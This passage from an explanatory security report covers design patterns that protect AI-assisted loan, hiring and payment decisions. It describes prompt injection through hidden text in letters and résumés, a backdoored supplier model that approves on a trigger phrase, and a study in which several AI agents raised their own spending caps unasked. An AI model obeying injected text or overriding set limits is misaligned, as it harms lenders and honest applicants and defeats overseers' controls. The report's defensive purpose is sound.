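# Security design patterns for AI-assisted business decisions: isolation, detection, failsafe and redundancy

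## How an AI recommendation becomes a business decision, and where it can be attacked

In an AI-assisted business decision, a company runs a case through a machine-learning model and uses the output to decide the case. Banks do this for loans and card payments, accounts departments for invoices, and employers for job applications. The model may be a statistical one that turns a few dozen numbers into a risk score, or a large language model (LLM) that reads documents and writes an assessment. Either way, people outside the company supply much of the input, and some of them stand to gain from a wrong result. Security design patterns for these systems are reusable arrangements of software, rules and people around the model. They limit the harm when someone manipulates the model, breaks into it or disables it.

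The harm occurs after the AI makes its recommendation, when money moves or a rejection goes out. Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes* that existing security frameworks address threats to the AI application but leave the surrounding business process underexplored. This section therefore starts with the business process.

### The decision pipeline

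A decision pipeline is the chain from incoming case data through model and rules to an action such as paying, approving or refusing. Take a lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Each consists of a form, bank data and documents that the applicant wrote, such as a letter explaining what the loan is for. An application goes through these steps:

1. The case data arrive: the form, the account history and the letter.
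2. Extraction software converts them into something a model can process. From the form and the account history it computes features, which are single values such as yearly income or the ratio of debt to income. From the letter it takes the plain text.
3. The model processes the features, the text or both.
4. The model outputs a recommendation, here "approve", "decline" or "refer", usually with a score. A recommendation has no effect until something acts on it.
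5. The decision module, usually ordinary code and business rules, turns the recommendation into an action. One rule might send every loan above a set amount to a loan officer, whatever the model's output.
6. The action follows: the lender pays out, refuses, or opens a file for the loan officer.
7. Months later the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and the lender adds that outcome to the data on which it trains the next version of the model.

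The feedback in the last step is slow and has gaps. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a successful fraud looks at first like any other default.

Data in this chain crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where it passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one that must check it. The letter crosses one when it arrives. The recommendation crosses another when it passes from the model to the decision module, because the model has just processed a stranger's text and the decision module can release money.

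This example assumes that people manipulate 100 of the 10,000 applications each month, a figure that doesn't come from any lender's records. The nearest large count comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector for hidden text flagged 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ, about 1%. Manual checks suggest that roughly one flag in seven was wrong, and the detector may have missed other cases. Loan fraud could be rarer or more common than that.

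### Where an attacker gets in

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the case data at decision time so that the model misjudges the case. A loan applicant might move a card balance to a relative's card for a week and state an income just above the level at which the recommendation changes. This counts as evasion only if the applicant's true risk stays the same. An applicant who really pays off the card has become a better borrower, so a higher score is correct.

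Poisoning works through the training or reference data, so it takes effect later. Suppose a fraud ring takes out dozens of small loans, names the same obscure employer on every form and repays on time. The next version of the model treats that employer's name as a sign of a good borrower. The ring then applies for large loans, naming the same employer, and disappears with the money.

Prompt injection is text in a document or message that a language model treats as an instruction. The applicant adds a line to the letter in white type on a white page, telling the model to recommend approval. A loan officer who opens the letter doesn't see the line, but the extraction software passes it to the model with the rest of the text. A scoring model that takes only numbers is immune to prompt injection. For an LLM, defences have to work on the text, the model itself or the actions its output can trigger.

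Many companies rent the model from a supplier. An intruder in the supplier's systems, or in the lender's own model service, can influence loan decisions without applying for a loan. The intruder could replace the model with a version that recommends approval whenever a certain phrase appears under "purpose of loan" and otherwise behaves as before. The lender's routine tests would not reveal the change unless they happened to contain the phrase. This intruder can set the recommendation for any of the 10,000 cases, whereas an applicant who evades the model gets one wrong recommendation.

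An attacker can deliberately make the model unavailable, for instance by flooding it with requests on the last working day of the month. The motive may be extortion or spite, but the attacker may also want a loan. If the lender's policy is to approve small loans whenever the model does not respond, the attacker can submit applications during the outage.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers have tested evasion and prompt injection on models of the kind that businesses use. How much a result means for a lender depends largely on what the attacker knew and could change. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data. They call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and training data, and black-box if the attacker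 sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. They also stress that an attack must be feasible. For example, nobody can alter a date of birth, and a total debt must still equal the sum of its parts.

For credit scoring, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, took feasibility seriously. They used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform, and trained three types of model to separate repaid loans from defaults. Their main attacks were white-box. The simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method, computes an altered case x′ from the original x:

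x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on the case, θ is its parameters and y is the true outcome. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which the error grows for each field, and the attack moves the field by ε in that direction. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed changes only to fields that an applicant could plausibly influence: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance and utilisation of revolving credit, loan purpose and postcode.

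They measured the damage with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For logistic regression, a standard scoring method, the AUC fell moderately, from 0.904 to 0.862, and the number of loans the model marked as likely defaults fell by about 7%, from 17,232 to 15,947. In a preliminary run at the same strength, without the limit on fields, the AUC dropped to between 0.74 and 0.78, so an experiment that ignores feasibility can considerably overstate the danger. Even the restricted attack was generous to the attacker, because it could move a field by a tenth of its range. A few very high earners can stretch the range of incomes so far that a tenth of it is a large change for an ordinary applicant.

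Most applicants also lack full access to the model. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who, like a loan applicant, sees only the decision. Their method ranks the fields by influence and changes them until the decision flips. It then repeatedly halves the distance between the last unsuccessful version and the first successful one to find the point where the decision changes. Finally, it moves fields back towards their original values as long as the result holds. They report success rates above 90% across model types, with few queries per case. The method keeps every value within its valid range but is not limited to fields an applicant controls. At a real lender, each query may also require a new application, which leaves a trace.

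The evidence on card fraud is thinner. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an attack that learns by trial and error, notes that only a handful of studies had examined such attacks on card-fraud detection. *Foe for Fraud*, by Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), used 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With white-box access and the gradient method described above, the attack cut the share of frauds caught by a logistic regression model from 92% to 56%. This result does not show that a thief with a stolen card could do the same. To protect customers, the publishers of the data had replaced 28 of the 30 fields with mathematical mixtures of the original ones. The attack changed those mixtures directly, and no real purchase may be able to produce the changed values.

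The clearest evidence on attacks through text comes from recruitment. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one résumé. The sentence either only praised the candidate or told the model to classify the candidate as superior to everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. The table shows the average number of places the résumé gained and the share of runs in which it rose.

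| Résumé with the added sentence | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 places (86%) | 0.6 places (7%) |
| One of ten equal candidates | Instruction | 4.1 places (85%) | 2.4 places (60%) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 places (41%) | 0.0 places (7%) |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | Instruction | 6.5 places (93%) | 2.6 places (46%) |

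The mixed pool held five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years' experience. If a model would otherwise rank the stronger five first, a weaker candidate starts in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places moves that candidate almost to the top. Both models now have successors, in which the effects may differ in size.

The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it came close to zero once about 80% of the pool did so. Baxi and colleagues attribute this to competition for a fixed number of top places. The same effect would not protect a lender, because its model assesses each application separately and approving one fraudulent application does not displace another.

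More than 90% of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contained no instructions, only extra skills or invented experience for software to pick up. The researchers class these passages as prompt injection too, but under this report's definitions they are evasion. Some dated from 2019, before LLM screening was common. The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

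None of these experiments bears on poisoning, a compromised supplier or a deliberate outage.

### Why reliability figures do not carry over to security

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a scanner misreading a digit or a server running out of memory. Engineers estimate how often faults occur by counting them in a sample. The estimate holds as long as future cases resemble the sample, but it does not hold under attack, because an attacker searches for a case that fails and submits it.

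A model's error rate on ordinary cases doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to find a case that fails. Suppose tests on past loans show that the model wrongly approves 2% of the applications it should decline. If 100 ordinary bad applications arrive, the lender can expect about two wrong approvals. But if one person submits 100 variants of a single bad application, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if each variant has only an independent 2% chance. An attacker who learns from each answer, as in the method of Kazoom and colleagues, should need far fewer attempts. Once a variant passes, the attacker can use the same approach in every later application until the lender changes something.

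Niewzwaag and colleagues compared targeted gradient attacks with random corruption, which set some of the permitted values to their minimum or maximum, roughly as a broken data feed might. The two did similar damage to the AUC, which was between 0.855 and 0.864 under corruption, depending on the model, and between 0.862 and 0.873 under the attacks. A lender who monitored only the AUC could not tell them apart. But corruption raised the number of predicted defaults, which would lead a lender to refuse more people, while the attacks lowered it, which would lead a lender to approve more loans that will default.

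Reliability calculations also multiply the failure rates of components that fail independently, but an attack can make components fail together, which invalidates this step too. Fok and colleagues took the 36 altered frauds that had got past their logistic regression model and ran them through a random forest, a different type of model that normally missed about 5% of frauds. If the models had failed independently, the random forest would have missed about two of the 36, but it missed 34. This is probably partly because the two models had learned from the same data, and the experiment included no random changes of the same size for comparison. Even so, multiplying the models' failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of an altered fraud getting past both.

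### Design patterns and the four kinds of control

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, described independently of any particular technology. In *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems*, Heiland, Hauser and Bogner (2023) write that a pattern has at least a name, a problem, a solution and the consequences of using it. The consequences matter a good deal in security because every control has drawbacks and most introduce new weaknesses. Four kinds of pattern apply to the loan pipeline.

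Isolation limits what a component can read, write and trigger, which limits the damage if it is compromised. The lender might run the model on a separate machine that has no route to the payment system and can return only one of three words and a score. An injected instruction could still produce a false "approve" for that application, but it could not send a payment or open another customer's file.

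Detection means looking for signs of manipulation in the cases, in the model's outputs or in the traffic to the model service. The lender can compare the stated income with the account history, or the extracted text with what is visible on the page. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, and these errors burden honest applicants. A detector also has to work against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks to defeat it.

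A failsafe responds to a fault or suspected attack by putting the system in a state chosen in advance to limit harm. Often that state is a fallback, in which a rule set, a simpler model or a person decides in place of the lender's main model. A control that fails closed blocks the action when it stops working, and one that fails open lets the action through. The lender whose small loans went out during the outage had a control that failed open.

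Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. For example, two models from different suppliers could both assess each application. An adjudicator, the component that combines their outputs, would approve an application only where the models agree. The benefit depends on diversity, meaning differences that make the models less likely to fail on the same case. Without diversity, one cause can make both models fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

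Software architects already know and catalogue such patterns. Heiland and colleagues collected 70 for AI systems from 51 sources and put nine under security and safety. They define a pattern as a "proven" solution, yet 42 of the 70 appeared in only one source. In one of the nine security and safety patterns, fixed rules decide what to do with a model's prediction. Its entry lists lower risk and a more complex architecture as consequences but gives no examples. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has separate entries for a sandbox that isolates an AI component, a validator that monitors its results, a switch that turns it off, a decision-maker that combines several models, and redundant identical components. Both catalogues' templates have fields for benefits or consequences and for related patterns, but neither has a field for measured results, including results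 against an attacker. Newer catalogues may do better. Separate entries also make it easy to miss how far the controls depend on one another. For example, a detector that flags a loan application achieves little unless the decision module holds the payment and another person or system can decide the case.

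## Separating the model from the decision module

If a lender gives its LLM a tool that pays out loans, adds the lending policy to its instructions and lets it process applications, anyone who can steer the model's output can release money. Isolation prevents this by splitting the work between a model service and a decision module. The model service can only return a recommendation, which the decision module checks against the lender's rules and records. Only the decision module can instruct the payment system.

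Research on AI agents, which are language models that can operate software tools, recommends the same division. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes treating every action a model generates as an untrusted request that something outside the model must authorize. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes three phases. The model proposes an action from a finite list, a checker that is not a language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter carries it out. The checker is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same answer, so the lender can test it far more thoroughly than the model. A credit-scoring model that only returns a number is easier to separate than an agent because it has no tools to remove.

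### What the model service sends

The model service holds no credentials for payments, approvals or customer accounts. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies this rule to agents that handle refunds and payments. The LLM only emits proposals, and the component that executes them accepts only signed tokens from a separate authority. If an applicant's letter contains a hidden instruction to transfer money, the lender's model lacks the credentials to do so. An intruder who takes over the model service won't find payment credentials there either.

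The service returns a typed recommendation, a message with a fixed set of fields and a fixed range of values for each. The lender might allow these:

- the application number
- a hash of the case data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data
- one of the words "approve", "decline" and "refer"
- a score, as a whole number from 0 to 100
- the model's version and the time

The model's output to the decision module has no field for free text. Any explanation the model writes goes into a file for the loan officer, and the decision module never processes it. This stops an injected instruction from passing through the model's output into the next program. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the same restriction inside a language-model workflow, where the component that reads untrusted data may pass on values such as integers but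 no freeform text. Brauchler, in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, adds that ordinary code has to validate the types, because a second LLM checking the first could be manipulated by the same injected text.

Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers does not prevent an attacker from choosing among them. If a hidden line in an applicant's letter makes the model return "approve" with a score of 95, the output still passes every format check. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from NCC Group, a security firm that tests AI applications for clients, recommends treating a model as an agent of whoever supplied its least trusted input. By that standard, a recommendation based on an applicant's letter deserves about as much trust as the applicant's own claim that the loan is sound. This is probably too strict for a scoring model in which the applicant can influence only a few fields, but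 it is sensible for an LLM.

### What the decision module does with it

The decision module handles each recommendation in four steps.

1. It checks the message. A missing field, a fourth word or a score of 140 means that the case goes no further automatically.
2. It fetches the decisive facts from trusted records. For a loan these are the applicant's identity, the account that will receive the money, and the exposure, which is the total that the applicant would owe the lender.
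3. It applies hard limits, which are conditions that no recommendation can override.
4. It acts, and logs the recommendation, the facts, the rule that applied and the action.

Fetching the facts stops an attack that a format check would miss. If the model's output included the payout account, an injected instruction could replace the applicant's account number with another valid one, and the output would still pass the check. NCC Group therefore advises that trusted code should look up such values itself and bypass the LLM. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) does this with card details. Code checks and stores the number that the customer enters, and later steps read the stored value instead of model-generated text. The protection depends on how reliable the record is. Saving an income figure in a database does not make it trustworthy if the applicant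 typed it into the form, so the decision module should use the income visible in the account history.

Heiland and colleagues catalogue this pattern as "Encapsulating ML Models within Rule-based Safeguards". Their reason for it is that nobody can guarantee a model's predictions are correct, and that models are vulnerable to attacks, noisy data and drift (gradual change in the cases they receive). Their summary table describes the pattern slightly differently from the full entry, with the rules supplying the output for specific inputs. A lender may want both kinds of rule, but rules that supply the output replace the model for those inputs, whereas rules that only decide what to do with a prediction keep the model in use and limit its effect.

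A neighbouring entry, "Distinguish Business Logic from ML Model", recommends clear interfaces between the two to simplify maintenance. Models need regular retraining and business requirements change, and a clear interface lets the lender change either side without touching the other. The separation also improves security if different people are in charge of each side. ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, has published a similar proposal, in which AI teams own the model's components while platform and application teams own the conventional software around them. At the lender, the data scientists who retrain the model would then have no right to edit the loan limits.

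### The infrastructure underneath

Two programs that run on one machine under one account are not really separate. The lender can give the model and the decision module separate cloud accounts and networks, and allow only one connection between them, which the decision module uses to request and receive recommendations. An intruder in the model service then has no route to the payment system.

Least privilege means that each component gets only the access its task requires. The model service can read the application it is scoring but not the month's other 9,999, so injected text cannot make it fetch another customer's file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In a draft outline for predictive models, NIST (2026) extends least privilege from users to services, models and pipelines. One of the outline's two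 use cases is automated résumé screening. The outline also proposes controls for system partitioning, process isolation, integrity checks and restrictions on who may change a configuration, but so far it only lists them by name. It was still the latest text on predictive models in October 2026, according to the renamed project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

A digital signature reveals changes to a model file. The producer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered it since. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature before every use. In a format that NVIDIA describes, a single signature covers the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer (the part that splits text into units), so the check reveals whether an intruder has replaced any of them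 or the whole model. But Google's guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is sound, and a model trained on poisoned data still gets a valid signature. A lender that rents its model never receives the file, so it has to rely on the supplier to check it.

A signature on the file does not cover the model's output, as Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The model service therefore also signs each recommendation, which stops an intruder on the network from forging an "approve". The application number and the hash stop anyone from reusing a genuine "approve" for another application, or for the same application after someone has raised the amount. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, describes a payment protocol that similarly ties a payment authorisation to the exact content of the request. None of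 these measures protects against an intruder who controls the model service, because that intruder can sign false recommendations with the real key.

Finally, the model service must not be able to write to the rules, the limits or the decision module's code. Direct access is easy to block, but routine automation can leave an indirect path. For example, a nightly job might adjust the maximum loan so that the lender approves 40% of applications. If an attacker manipulates the model's recommendations to push approvals down for a while, the job raises the limit, and the attacker has changed a rule without having access to it. Hard limits should therefore not depend on the model's outputs.

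The lender can set a second maximum in the payment system, which would hold even if someone compromised the decision module. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) advises placing hard constraints, such as spending caps and approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. Policies that require interpretation, such as whether an approved recipient is appropriate, often have to be enforced elsewhere.

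### Three applications under the same rules

The lender's rules fit in a small table (the amounts are invented). The decision module checks the rows from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches.

| What the decision module finds | Recommendation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The message fails a check of format, range, signature or hash | Any | Hold and send to a loan officer |
| The identity is unconfirmed, or the payout account is not in the applicant's name | Any | Hold and send to a loan officer |
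| The loan is above €10,000, or total exposure would exceed €15,000 | Any | Send to a loan officer |
| Debt repayments would exceed 40% of the income in the account history | Any | Refuse |
| None of the above | Refer | Send to a loan officer |
| None of the above | Decline | Refuse |
| None of the above | Approve | Pay out |

In a clean application, a woman asks to borrow €6,000. She has no other loans with the lender, the account is in her name, and repayments would take 15% of her income. The model recommends "approve" with a score of 82. No limit applies, and the lender pays out the loan.

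Another applicant asks for €9,500 and hides an instruction in his letter. The model would otherwise have recommended "decline", but the instruction makes it return "approve" with a score of 91. His identity and account are genuine and repayments would take 35% of his income, so the lender pays him too and may lose most of the €9,500. The log entry looks much like the one for the clean case. An attacker who knows the limits will ask for an amount just below them. *AgentCap* notes the same weakness in expiry dates and rate limits, which cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits.

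A third applicant asks for €60,000. The hidden text in her letter also gives the number of an account in someone else's name. The model returns "approve" with a score of 98, but the case goes to a loan officer because of the amount. The account number in the letter has no effect, because the recommendation has no field for it and the decision module takes the account from the lender's records. Unless the letter also deceives the officer, the attack only wastes some of the officer's time.

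Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem about a function σ that maps each proposed action, with its parameters and context, to "allow" or "deny". If σ is deterministic, does not rely on a language model and covers every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is not on the list or that σ denies. They call this an authorization guarantee, not a behavioural one. For the lender, it means that no model output can lead to an automatic loan above €10,000, but it does not ensure that the loans below that amount are good ones.

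The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the hard part is meeting them. For example, an old batch job that pays every application marked "approve" in a database would bypass σ. NCC Group warns that developers who add a check to each function separately tend to forget one, and that function fails open. It is safer to deny every action by default and permit only the few that the process needs.

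The limits in the table apply only to individual loans. If an intruder in the supplier's systems changed every recommendation in a month to "approve", 10,000 loans of up to €10,000 could add up to €100 million. The lender therefore also needs a cap on total automatic payouts, perhaps €1.2 million a day if ordinary days reach about €0.9 million, although honest customers would have to wait on unusually busy days. The table also has no rule to limit the harm from false refusals. A compromised model that declined everyone would turn away hundreds of people and lose the lender a day's business, so the lender might also stop automatic refusals once they pass a set number.

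### How much rules catch in payment tests

The largest test of such a check is *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), which collected 4,371 attacks from a public competition in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money outside its policy. Uchibeke replayed the attacks in a simulated bank against 14 models, once with the model's payment requests going straight through and once with a deterministic check applied to them first. At the three policy levels that allowed payments only to listed recipients, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 with it.

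Uchibeke's company sells this kind of check, although he has released the data. Because many runs shared a competition session, he puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.38% per session (3 divided by 790 sessions). A correctly written rule that blocks unlisted recipients is almost guaranteed to score zero, so the test's other results are more informative. With the check in place, 25,370 runs still ended in a payment, so it did not reach zero by blocking everything. Most of the 140 failures came from eight sessions in which the attacker's messages falsely claimed that the recipient had already passed verification. Several models accepted the claim, but it did not affect the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list.

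Uchibeke did not judge whether the permitted payments were legitimate, and stresses that a recipient's presence on the list does not prove that they were. Checking payments against other records can catch some that are not. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tested whether AI agents spend money sensibly, repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of 141 recorded scam events. An accounts department can catch both with ordinary code that compares each invoice with past receipts and the supplier's price list. The other 29 events would need different safeguards.

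### Limits that the model can reach

A model may still be able to change a limit that is set outside its instructions. In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale tested this with a commercial wallet for AI agents. The user had capped the agent's spending, and the wallet provider's service enforced the cap. Raising the cap required the user's approval, but the agent could also access the channel that carried the approval. The researchers gave ten models a routine payment task that exceeded the cap, without mentioning the cap or how to change it, and ran each model 20 times.

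Without any attack in this experiment, nine of the ten models raised their own cap in at least one run. The tenth paid up to the cap every time and reported what was left. How often a model raised the cap was not closely related to its capability. When an attacker encouraged the agents to raise the cap, only seven models did so, and some models' transcripts show that they recognised the attack. In a third experiment, the agents' task involved no payments, but an attacker got five of the ten models to raise the cap and send money.

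The cap worked as designed, but the procedure for changing it was the weak point. That procedure must also be out of the model's reach. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval procedure can be secure if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls. A separate trusted device solves this only if its connections to both the person and the service are protected. The agent must not be able to read what the device shows the person or forge what the person enters. It also must not be able to read what the service sends to the device or forge what the device returns.

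The agents had broad access to a user's tools, and the study covers one wallet product. A model service that can only return a typed recommendation cannot attempt anything similar. The result matters more to a lender that uses an AI agent to maintain its software or operate the whole pipeline. Such a lender could require two employees to approve any change to a limit, using a system that no agent has credentials for.

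### When the rules almost never intervene

Whether the model and the decision module are separate for security purposes depends on what the module's rules would do if the model's recommendations were wrong. The two can therefore be separate even if a month of the lender's logs shows that the module followed the recommendation in nearly every case. They may not be separate for other purposes. The law, for instance, may treat a score that the lender always follows as the decision itself, regardless of the software used.

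The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the action differs from what the recommendation alone would have produced. If the rules change 150 of 10,000 outcomes, the rate is 1.5%. But a low rate can be misleading. In Uchibeke's test, the check denied only 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests at the three restricted levels, or 0.7%, because nearly all the others named a permitted recipient. Of the 187 denied requests, 148 named a forbidden recipient. The rules and the model may also reject the same applications on ordinary days. Many applicants whom the lender's model declines would also fail the 40% repayment rule, and these cases do not count as overrides even though the rule would stop the loan if someone manipulated the model into approving it.

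A replay test measures how much protection the decision module adds. The lender takes a past month's applications, replaces every recommendation with "approve" and counts the loans that the decision module would pay. Suppose the model originally recommended approving 4,000 of 10,000 applications and the lender paid 3,900 of them. If the replay pays 6,900, the rules have stopped half of the 6,000 applications that the model had not recommended for approval, and the daily cap has to contain the rest. If it pays 9,800, the decision module does little more than pass the recommendation on.

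The lender can then tighten the limits, but this may hold up honest customers. *SoK* describes the same trade-off for agents that spend money, where permissive policies let large unauthorised payments through and restrictive ones obstruct legitimate work. Uchibeke's test does not measure how often a check obstructs honest customers, because every request in it came from an attack. A lender can estimate this from its own records by counting the fully repaid loans that would have gone to a loan officer if the maximum had been €5,000 instead of €10,000.

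## Keeping untrusted text from steering a language model

The lender's hard limits did not stop the applicant from getting a €9,500 loan by hiding a line in his letter. How much such a line can influence the decision depends on how the lender lets the model read the letter.

Untrusted text can do two kinds of harm. Spread means text in one application affects something outside it, such as another applicant's result, another customer's file or a payment. Distortion means the text changes the recommendation on its own application. The two need separate treatment because a design that completely prevents spread may do almost nothing about distortion.

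### Why a letter can act as an instruction

A database can receive a command separately from the data. A program first sends the command "find the customer with this name", and what the database will do is fixed before the name arrives. If someone types a command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

A language model receives instructions and data in the same input. The lender's software joins its own instructions, the form and the letter into one string and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes each token of its answer from all the tokens before it. Markers in the string show which part came from the lender, and developers train models to give that part priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that no software enforces. A sentence in the letter can therefore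 influence the answer in the same way as a sentence from the lender.

Changing the prompt or rewording the document helps, but not reliably. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested these defences against injected text disguised as ordinary material from the document's field. Paraphrasing each document before the agent processed it worked better than the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. The benefit varied by model, and a defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku might do nothing for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In finance, no prompting-based defence fully removed the risk.

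Brauchler advises developers to design the application so that a successful prompt injection achieves little. He concludes that trying to stop injection inside the model is the wrong approach.

### Six patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to keep untrusted text from steering a language model. All six follow the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

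With an **action selector**, the model reads only the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions. A lender's chatbot might show the balance, send the repayment schedule or link to the password page. The software passes the result to the customer without showing it to the model, so hidden text in a stored document cannot steer the model. Customers can still word a request so that the model picks the wrong action, but only one from the list. Developers have to foresee every useful request, and the model cannot assess documents because it never sees them.

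In **plan then execute**, the model reads the request and fixes a list of steps before it sees any other data. It can use the data to fill in the steps but cannot add new ones. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan is to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a second email, though it can change the text of the first. Steps that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that injected text could turn a plan to find and move files into one that puts sensitive files on a public drive. The pattern does not suit tasks where the next step depends on the data.

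**Map-reduce** uses a separate model call for each document. The call receives only that document and returns a tightly limited value, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the values, or a second model does so without access to the documents. An accounts department could use this to pick the month's invoices out of a folder. A malicious file could cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it could not change how the model classifies the other files. The department has to decide in advance which values a call may return, and it cannot make comparisons that require reading two documents together.

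Simon Willison proposed the **dual model** pattern in 2023. A planning model uses tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in named variables, which the planning model can pass on without seeing their contents. For example, the planning model can request that a reminder be sent to "the address in variable 1", and ordinary code inserts the address. Injected text cannot choose a tool, but it can put a wrong address into the variable. As Brauchler notes, both roles can use the same underlying model with different permissions. The software must also hide the quarantined model's answers from the planning model in every later turn. The pattern is less suited to tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains.

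In the **code then execute** pattern, the planning model writes a complete program, including conditions and loops, before any untrusted data arrives. The program calls tools and quarantined models as it runs. Injected text can change values and influence which branches run, but it cannot add a branch. The planning model must have the format of every tool's output in advance, and it cannot react to unexpected data.

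**Context minimisation** defends against users who put an injection in their own message. The model turns the message into something narrower, such as a database query. The software then deletes the message before the model sees the results and writes its reply. A customer who asks for a car quote and adds an order to grant a huge discount can influence the query but not the reply. The reply also cannot address anything the query left out. Any summary of the message that stays in the context needs fixed fields too, because free text can carry the injection.

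### From résumés to loan letters

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten cases, including an assistant that screens résumés. The simplest design puts all the résumés into one prompt, which allows both harms. A candidate can use their résumé to tell the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company (spread) or to name this candidate the best (distortion).

Another design ranks the résumés by how closely they resemble the job requirements, without a language model reading them. Hidden instructions then have no effect on the ranking, although candidates can still try to raise their position by copying phrases from the job advertisement. If the company asks a model to summarise the top résumés, any instructions hidden in them can work again.

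Map-reduce allows more flexible criteria. A separate, isolated model call reads each résumé and either fills in fields such as years of experience and highest degree or returns a score. Code then ranks the candidates. The dual model pattern can be added to produce written comparisons. The planning model writes a template such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others," and quarantined models supply the values. Text in a résumé could still cause its quarantined model to report too many years.

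Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could get the same boost from a particularly good-looking résumé. This is less reassuring for a lender. A lie about income is a claim that the lender can check against the account history, whereas an injected score of 95 leaves nothing to check. Map-reduce still seems the best fit for loan letters, but each call should return facts instead of a score. A fresh model call with no tools and no memory of other letters could fill in three fields:

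- the purpose of the loan, from a list of ten
- the amount that the letter mentions
- whether the letter mentions other debts: yes, no or unclear

Code checks the amount against the form and the debts against the account history. A conventional scoring model, which takes only numbers, then computes the recommendation. Every application goes through the same steps, which the lender's developers can write once, so the lender does not need a planning model. The dual model and code-then-execute patterns are more useful for an assistant that answers loan officers' varied requests.

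### One malicious letter among three

Suppose the lender approves applications that score 70 or more. Anna, Ben and Carl apply on the same day. Carl hides a line in his letter telling the model to give him 95 and everyone else less than 40. The table uses invented scores to show what happens if the model follows that instruction whenever it can.

| Applicant | No hidden line | One call for all three letters | One call per letter | One call per letter, letter worth at most 10 points |
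|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 78, approve | 35, decline | 78, approve | 78, approve |
| Ben | 74, approve | 38, decline | 74, approve | 74, approve |
| Carl | 45, decline | 95, approve | 95, approve | 52, decline |

If a single call reads all three letters, Carl's line causes both harms. Separate calls protect Anna and Ben even if the model follows every instruction it reads, because the call that reads Carl's letter has no access to their applications, but Carl still gets his loan in that case.

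In the last column, the model only fills in the three fields, which contribute at most 10 of the 100 points. Carl's letter would have earned 3 points without the hidden line. The line can raise that to 10, which is still too few to change the decision. Distortion is still possible, but it now helps only applicants whose undistorted score is between 60 and 69.

In hiring, scoring each résumé in a separate call also stops one résumé from changing another's score. But if the shortlist has only ten places, a candidate with an inflated score can still push someone else off it.

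Anna and Ben are protected only as long as no model later reads the letters together. A model would do so if it wrote a monthly report from all the letters or searched old case files. The letters could also poison the next model if it is trained on them.

### Labels that follow the data

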